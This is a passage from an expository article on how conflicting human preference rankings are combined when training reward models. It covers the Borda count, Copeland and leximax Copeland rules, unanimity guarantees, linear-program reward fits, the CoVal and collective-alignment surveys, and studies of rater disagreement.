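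Unanimity is also rare when many people label the same pair, and one careless label can break it. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A violation would then mean giving the higher reward to a response that is worse on all three.

### Larger reward models

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials in the features, which can include squares and products of features up to some fixed degree.

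The proof places the responses so that a simple formula, minus the sum of the two features, produces the best possible scores. It uses enough responses that no other polynomial of the allowed degree gives the same scores. It then adds a near-copy of one response with slightly more of both features. Each type of annotator values one of the features, so both types prefer the copy, but the formula gives it a lower score than the original. The construction needs eight responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

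They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. The construction uses 27 responses for a network with two hidden units and 1,683 for one with ten. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers can fail in the same way.

These results fix the model's size first and then construct ballots for which the Borda guarantee fails. They show that no fixed size preserves the guarantee for every dataset, but they don't show that a particular large model fails on the data it was trained on. For any given set of ballots, a large enough model could give each response its own score, and the guarantee would hold again.

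### More even comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether better data could help. A linear reward compares two responses using only the difference between their features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that standard training respects unanimity, even on comparisons that aren't in the data, if the differences in the data cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two annotators weight the features differently.

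With such even data, the closer the model's weights are in direction to an annotator's, the better they fit that annotator's labels. If the model reversed a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards the direction everyone prefers would bring them closer to every annotator's weights and lower the total loss. The original weights therefore can't have been the best fit.

In the example, the difference between R and P is 100 times as long as the difference between R and R′. A developer can scale every difference to length 1 before training, which doesn't change any annotator's preferences. The fitted weights then become about −0.4 for length and 2.0 for warmth. R′ now scores higher than R, and P scores far higher than S. But Q scores higher than P, even though ten of the fifteen annotators prefer P.

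This fits the paper's finding that perfectly even data still doesn't guarantee agreement with majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether such agreement is desirable. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, following every majority means copying the first group's weights exactly, and a shift of two percentage points means switching to the second group's.

Real data won't cover all directions evenly, and even coverage isn't enough if the lengths vary. The paper suggests reweighting the existing comparisons or collecting new ones in neglected directions, but it doesn't test either on a real dataset. Both remedies, like the weights that protect against near-duplicates, depend on whether the features reflect differences that matter to annotators, since scaling up a difference in punctuation, for example, only adds noise.

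### Leximax Copeland

The developer could instead train on one label per pair, the majority's choice. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this reproduces the majority ranking whenever there is one and the linear model can represent it. But when the reward must be linear, no method that uses only the majority's choice in each pair can always rank one response above another when everyone prefers it.

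The proof uses nine responses, each described by four features. Eight are specialists, each with a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. The ninth is a compromise with 0.2 on every feature. Five annotators each rank a specialist first and the compromise second, and the compromise beats every specialist head to head. But no set of feature weights gives it the highest score. If the largest weight has absolute value w, the compromise scores at most 0.8w, while one of the specialists scores w.

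Some specialist must therefore rank above the compromise. Whichever specialist the method puts there, all five annotators could prefer the compromise to it on a different set of ballots with the same head-to-head winners. The method can't avoid this mistake because its input doesn't show which wins were unanimous.

The paper's solution is *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It adapts Copeland's rule to a linear reward:

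1. Count each response's head-to-head wins.
2. List every unanimous preference. The final ranking must respect all of them.
3. Find the response with the most wins that some set of weights can rank first without breaking a unanimous preference. Put it first.
4. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, until every response has a place.

In the example with P, Q, R and R′, the head-to-head wins give the order P, Q, R′, R. The ten annotators' own weights produce this ranking, so the method returns it. In general, the method preserves unanimous preferences and matches the majority ranking when the model can represent it. It also ranks a response first if a majority of annotators do, and moving the winning response up on a ballot never makes it lose first place.

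These guarantees have several drawbacks. Each test of whether suitable weights exist is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints, and the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of responses. The developer also has to know which response the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous, though she could estimate both from a sample of comparisons. Finally, even if two groups of annotators would each produce the same ranking, pooling their ballots can produce a different one.

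The method also assumes that every annotator ranks by a weighted sum of the features. If some don't, there may be no weights consistent with all the unanimous preferences, and then, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, the method can't fill even first place. On the fifteen ballots with firmness as the only feature, it would need a negative weight to keep C above D, and would return BCDA, with the Condorcet winner last.

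### A linear program that always has a solution

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about annotators and give each response a correction of its own:

reward = weighted sum of features + correction.

A single linear program finds the weights and corrections that minimize the sum of the absolute corrections. It requires every unanimous preference and every majority preference to hold by at least a small margin, except for some majority preferences that it drops to break cycles. It limits each weight to between −1 and 1 because ever larger weights could otherwise replace corrections. The program always has a solution because the corrections alone could produce any ranking. If the total correction is zero, the features are enough to satisfy all the constraints.

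A response that nobody ranked has no correction, so its reward comes from the weights alone, which may violate the constraints. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for each pair on which the weighted sum falls short of the margin. The corrected rewards still satisfy every constraint, and the weights alone usually reverse fewer preferences than in the first version, though they may still reverse some.

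The researchers tested both versions on rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements intended to help groups find common ground. In each group, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 groups and 2,000 statements in total, with an embedding of 768 numbers as the features. The table gives the share of preferences that the weights alone reversed.

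| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear Bradley–Terry** | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| **Linear program, first version** | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| **Linear program, second version** | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison favours the linear programs in two ways. They are designed to match the majority preferences that the table counts, whereas Bradley–Terry is designed to predict individual labels. The researchers also stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 steps and held its weights between −1 and 1, so the model may not have reached its best fit.

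More importantly, they measured these rates on the same rankings they had used for fitting. The test shows that the programs find weights that match known majorities, but not that those weights work on new statements, which is what a reward model is for. A close fit is not surprising with 768 weights and only three independent differences between the four statements in each group.

The advantage on unanimous preferences also disappeared in most tests with fewer features. In eight further experiments, some with 100 groups, the researchers compressed the embedding to between 25 and 500 numbers. The second version still reversed fewer preferences overall in all eight, but Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous ones in five. With 500 features, Bradley–Terry reversed 3.3% of unanimous preferences, compared with 5.1% for the linear program. This is probably because the program penalizes a shortfall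 equally on a 3–2 majority and a 5–0 one, while Bradley–Terry counts every label.

### Finer features and majority cycles

Adding features may also reveal conflicts between annotators that a simpler model would hide. In the second profile, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If X and Z have identical features, the model has to give them the same score. Y wins 5 of 15 votes against X and 11 of 15 against Z, or 16 of 30 overall, so a slightly higher score for Y fits these totals. These scores hide the cycle and can't represent the 9–6 preference for Z over X. With features that distinguish all three responses, the model can score Z above X, but no set of scores can match all three majorities.

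*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into one part that comes from treating different responses as the same and another that comes from preferences no set of scores can reproduce. As features become finer, the first part shrinks and a lower limit on the second rises. The same split applies to direct preference optimization. In experiments on simulated preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the first part fell and the second rose as the researchers added dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

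Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one, but the split alone doesn't establish this. They assume that finer features keep every distinction the coarser ones made, so a model with the finer features could copy the coarser model's scores, and its lowest possible total loss can't be higher. If the measured total rises, something else must be the cause, such as how the researchers fitted the scores or limited their range. The result is more useful as a warning that a larger reward model won't remove the loss from conflicting majorities.

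### From scores to response frequencies

Even if a developer considers her reward model's ranking fair, how often the trained model gives each response also depends on the starting model and on the gaps between scores. This is because policy training multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(β × score).

The next table uses the standard scores for the fifteen ballots, which put C first. It also uses the starting model from the discussion of sampled candidates, which recommends course of action A half the time.

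| Response | Starting model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 10 | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| **B** | 15% | 10% | 0.1% | 20% |
| **C** | 30% | 38% | 86% | 47% |
| **D** | 5% | 1% | almost 0% | 0% |

C has the highest score, and the ranking is the same at every β, but with β = 1 the policy still gives A most often. It gives C more often than A only when β exceeds about 2.2. By β = 10, it almost never gives B, the clarifying question, although a fifth of the annotators rank B first.

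Respecting a unanimous preference doesn't guarantee that the model will give the preferred response more often than the other one, either. If everyone prefers C to D and C has the higher score, training raises the odds of C relative to D. But if the starting model gave D often enough, D will remain the more common response.

This matters especially for leximax Copeland because its guarantees cover only the ranking. Many sets of weights produce the same ranking, and the method provides no basis for preferring one scale to another. The same is true of the depth scores from the rank-by-rank count.

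Repeating the process makes the frequencies more extreme. Dong and colleagues analyse training in rounds. Each round fits a new reward to the current policy's responses, then multiplies each response's current probability by exp(β × score). Nothing in this version pulls the policy back towards the starting model. They show that the policy can settle only when all the responses it still gives have the same score.

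A developer who wants each response to appear in proportion to its first places could work backwards from the formula. With β = 1, each score must equal the logarithm of the ratio of target frequency to starting frequency. This gives C 0.44, B 0.29 and A −0.41, while D would need a score of minus infinity. B scores higher than A, although a majority prefers A to B and more annotators rank A first. The starting model recommends a course of action more often than the target and asks clarifying questions less often, so the scores have to correct for both. With a different starting model, the same fifteen ballots would give different scores.

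## Whether the choice of rule changes results in practice

The fifteen ballots are invented, and the methods pick different winners from them. On real prompts, annotators may agree often enough for every reasonable method to pick the same response. Even where the winners differ, the difference might disappear once a developer has trained a reward model and a policy on thousands of prompts. To find out, we need many people to rank the responses to each prompt, and the responses must differ in more than wording.

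### OpenAI's survey and CoVal

OpenAI has collected rankings close to this description. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them between five and 20 prompts on which the best behaviour is a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt. A language model had written most or all of these to represent different views of the ideal answer. (OpenAI's first account includes one ordinary GPT-4o response per prompt, and a later one doesn't.)

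OpenAI used the survey to check the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, not to pick winning responses.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the survey into a dataset of about 1,000 prompts. Each prompt therefore has at most about 20 rankings on average, so a typical profile is about the size of the fifteen-ballot example.

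To get a single crowd ranking for a prompt, they number the positions on each person's ranking, average the numbers for each response and sort the averages. This is equivalent to the Borda count, since with four responses the average position is 4 minus the Borda score per ballot. On the fifteen ballots, C averages 1.93, A 2.13, B 2.47 and D 3.47, so C comes first, as it does in the standard fit.

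The survey also collected reasons for the rankings. A ranking can show that someone prefers C to A, but not whether they like having several options or just the longer answer. After ranking the responses, participants rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. On a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average wanted arguments on both sides and didn't want a one-sided stance.

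Hitzig and colleagues use these ratings to score responses. Each criterion a response meets adds to the score its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same rating from one person. A shorter version of the rubric keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

The ratings record how strongly annotators feel, but averaging them is another way of combining conflicting views. Suppose the criterion is "ask a clarifying question first". The ten annotators who rank B first or second rate this criterion 6, and the five who rank B last rate it −10. The average is 0.67, so the criterion would hardly affect the score, although all fifteen annotators have firm opinions about it.

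### Predicting one person and predicting the crowd

A follow-up study tested the rubrics on new responses to 140 of the prompts. It had 982 participants, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. For each prompt, they ranked three responses: the original favourite, a rewrite that followed the rubric, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

When a participant preferred one response to another, the preferred response had the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues found that the scores and the crowd's average ranking put 75% of pairs in the same order with the full rubric and 76% with the short one.

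The second figure is higher because averaging removes the minority on each pair. Suppose that on every pair, 72% of participants side with the crowd's ranking. A score that matches the crowd on 75% of pairs would then predict individual choices

0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61%

of the time. If the score matched the crowd on every pair, it would still be right about individuals only 72% of the time, because no single score can agree with both sides of a split.

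With a 72:28 split, two participants picked at random agree about 60% of the time. A score that is right 61% of the time therefore predicts a participant's choice about as well as another participant's choice would. This is only a rough reconstruction, because real splits vary from pair to pair and the rubrics probably do better on lopsided pairs.

Neither figure shows whether people disagreed because they chose carelessly between similar rewrites or because they wanted different kinds of answer.

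The 75% match also depends on the Borda count, because the crowd's order is based on average positions. On the fifteen ballots, a rubric that scored A above C would be marked wrong on that pair, even though eight of the fifteen annotators also ranked A above C. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct way to combine preferences, but they report the match only for the Borda count.

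On the four original responses, the full rubric matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the short one on 58%, although the people who wrote the criteria had seen those responses. The two studies used different kinds of response, so the figures aren't directly comparable. One possible reason for the lower match is that the crowd's order came from at most about 20 people per prompt in the first study and as many as 140 in the second. With so few rankings, chance partly determines the order of close pairs.

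### Which responses the same rankings would rule out

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses CoVal to directly compare rules for deciding which responses a group should accept, with no limit on how many, rather than for picking a winner. The paper combines the rankings with participants' marks for unacceptable responses to make 319 elections with four candidates each.

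The simplest rule they consider accepts any response that a fixed share of people find acceptable. Another gives minorities a veto by letting a group block a response if all its members find it unacceptable and all rank enough of the candidates above it. A group that makes up a third of the voters must rank more than two-thirds of the candidates above the response, and the required share is smaller for larger groups.

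Suppose the five annotators who rank B last find it unacceptable and the other ten accept it. B passes a 50% threshold, with ten of fifteen annotators accepting it. Under the veto rule, the five can block B because they all rank three-quarters of the candidates (three of four) above it, and that share is larger than the two-thirds of annotators outside their group. Any four of the five could also block it.

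The researchers ran the rules on five datasets, which also covered political elections and moral dilemmas. Rules that can violate a principle in theory, such as protection for minorities, also violated it on the real data. So the choice of rule can change which responses a real group of people accepts. The researchers didn't train a model on the results, so the study can't show whether users would notice the difference.

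### Voting on answers that models ranked

Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, compared three counting rules on the same ballots, which came from language models rather than people. For each question, they sampled eight responses from a model, each ending with a ranking of possible answers, and combined the eight rankings with each rule.

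The rules were instant runoff, the Borda count and reciprocal rank, which gives an answer 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Reciprocal rank gives first places much more weight than Borda does, but C still wins under it on the fifteen ballots, with 10 points to A's 8.8.

They tested ten models on six tasks. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of the models, LLaMA-3-8B. The first column of results comes from the usual method, which samples single answers and picks the most common one.

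| Task | Single answers | Instant runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common sense** | 78.7 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| **School science** | 86.8 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| **Algebra problems** | 66.9 | 74.0 | 70.9 | 75.2 |
| **Factual completion** | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| **Dates** | 71.8 | 72.1 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| **Unscrambling words** | 24.0 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| **Average** | 68.0 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 71.6 |

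For this model, collecting rankings helped more than choosing the best way to count them. The same was true of most of the other models, although with GPT-4 both differences were less than half a point. Taking the top answer from a single ranking didn't reliably help, so the improvement came from combining several rankings.

For every model, the three rules' averages across the six tasks were within about 1.1 points of one another. The rules differed more on individual tasks, and the largest gap was 4.3 points, on the algebra problems in the table. The Borda count had the lowest average for all ten models, but it did better than instant runoff on factual completion for seven of them.

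Borda probably did slightly worse because most of these questions have one right answer. A model's ordering of the wrong answers may be almost arbitrary even when its first choice is well founded. Borda gives the difference between fourth and fifth place the same weight as the difference between first and second, whereas reciprocal rank gives it a tenth of the weight. When people rank several acceptable responses, the lower places may carry more information, so the result doesn't show that Borda is worse for preference labels.

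The voters also differ from a panel of annotators, because eight samples from one model are more like one person answering eight times than eight people with different tastes. If the model has a misconception, most of the samples will share it. The experiment is good evidence that the rule makes little difference when the voters are similar and the question has a correct answer, but it doesn't show whether the rule matters when people want different things.

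### How much the voters disagree

If raters largely agree, we would expect different rules for combining their labels to give similar results. *STABLEVAL* (2026) includes a dataset on abusive conversations in which raters were unanimous on 78.4% of items. Majority voting and two methods that estimate each rater's reliability ranked the systems in the same order, but there were only two systems, so the rankings had little room to differ.

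*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a slightly stronger example, ranks five versions of a small Llama model that differ in whose preferences shaped their training. Borda, Copeland, Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce and Kemeny all produce the same order. The rules compare finished models across many prompts, so a model that is usually better comes out ahead under any of them. The result doesn't show how using different rules to combine the training labels would have affected the models.

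Freedman varied both the jurors and the rule. Her jurors were simulated people whose preferences on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft were meant to resemble those of people in the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She drew each jury of 30 at random 200 times and recorded which response won most often under each of four rules.

The rules agreed in seven of the nine cases where all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of the three where the jury mixed all three centuries. In the other two mixed cases, instant runoff and counting first places picked one response, while Borda and Copeland picked another. Freedman suggests that the rule may matter more for diverse juries.

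Her table supports this only in part. Jurors from the 20th century had almost unrelated rankings, with an average correlation of 0.08 or 0.09, yet the rules agreed on all three questions. The rules disagreed in two single-century cases, both involving 21st-century jurors, whose rankings were much more alike (0.40 and 0.49). Average agreement among voters therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the choice of rule will matter.

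The choice of jurors often made a larger difference than the choice of rule. On gender equality, each century's jury picked a different response, and all four rules agreed within each century. Random variation between juries also mattered. On the marriage question, the most frequent instant-runoff winner for the mixed jury won in 41% of the draws. Freedman wrote the jurors' values by hand and tested only three questions, and she considers the experiment too small for general conclusions about voting rules.

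### Models trained on the same human ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, comes closest to testing the whole process, from conflicting human labels to trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, marking on a five-point scale how much they agreed that it was toxic, helpful, emotionally aware and so on. Raters gave different ratings in about 85% of cases.

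The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used direct preference optimization to train seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored how toxic the trained models' responses were. The table gives the average change compared with no training.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| **Every rating** | −0.242 |
| **Average rating for each response** | −0.229 |
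| **Majority rating** | −0.158 |
| **One rater's rating, chosen without regard to the others** | −0.146 |
| **Only responses with unanimous ratings** | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information that is lost in a majority vote.

Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, so a dataset that keeps every rating is about three times as large as one with a single rating per response. The unanimous set would contain only about 260 responses, so its poor result could be due to its small size rather than the loss of minority views.

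The averaged ratings are more informative, because they also supply one label per response and did almost as well as the full data. If three raters give a response 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity, the majority rating is 2 but the average is 3, so the third rater's strong objection still affects the label. This fits the authors' explanation. However, three raters using a five-grade scale will often all choose different grades, leaving no majority, and the majority set may have been smaller for that reason.

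The result resembles the difference between training on every label (Borda) and training on majority labels (Copeland). But participants graded each response separately instead of ranking responses against each other, so the study doesn't test either voting rule.

The outcome measure is also narrow. If one person in three finds a response toxic, giving that person more influence will tend to produce a more cautious model, but a toxicity score doesn't measure whether the other two would prefer that model. The finding is directly useful to developers who want to reduce toxicity. It is less relevant to advice or poems, where the minority's preference isn't a warning.

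In the same study, the way the researchers recorded and combined ratings affected toxicity scores at least as much as whether men or women supplied them. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority was 0.084, and the difference between a five-point scale and a binary one was 0.044. These comparisons are rough, and only the one between men and women used equal amounts of data.

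*RE-PO* (2025) also changes how training uses a fixed set of human labels. It estimates the reliability of each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref, one of the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues found frequent disagreement. Training then relies less on the labels of annotators with low estimates. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test judged by a language model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model.

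These are fairly large improvements for a change in weighting, though the method's developers reported them. The results also don't show whether the method gives less influence only to unreliable annotators or also to people with unusual tastes. A method that does both could do well on AlpacaEval, because the judge is a single model with its own preferences, not the group that supplied the labels.

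### The missing comparison

A short search found no study that trains language models on the same human rankings under different counting rules. OpenAssistant used ranked pairs and did not try another rule. The tests of linear reward rules measured how well the rules fit the same rankings they were fitted to, and the tests of voting-based losses used synthetic preferences.

The first part of the comparison would need no training. OpenAI has released its survey data, so a researcher could count the ballots on each prompt by Borda, rank by rank and by head-to-head majorities, and record how often the winners differ. The researcher should also resample each prompt's ballots at random and record how often each rule's winner changes. If the Borda winner changes between samples more often than it differs from the majority winner, recruiting more annotators would probably help more than changing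 the rule.

In the second part, the researcher would train the same starting model on each rule's results, using the same prompts and number of labels. She would also have to keep the trained models equally far from the starting model. Otherwise she might mistake the effect of larger score gaps, which majority labels tend to produce, for the effect of a different ranking. Several training runs per rule would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

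New people from the same population would then rank the models' responses to new prompts and mark which ones they find acceptable. Because an average win rate favours the Borda count, the researcher should also report how many people receive an acceptable response, how many receive their favourite, and how the worst-served group fares.

OpenAI's data may be too small for this second part, since it covers about 1,000 prompts and InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000. Even if models trained on so few prompts turned out alike, the rule might still matter with more data. The prompts are also deliberately contentious, so a difference found on them could overstate the effect on everyday requests for advice or email drafts.
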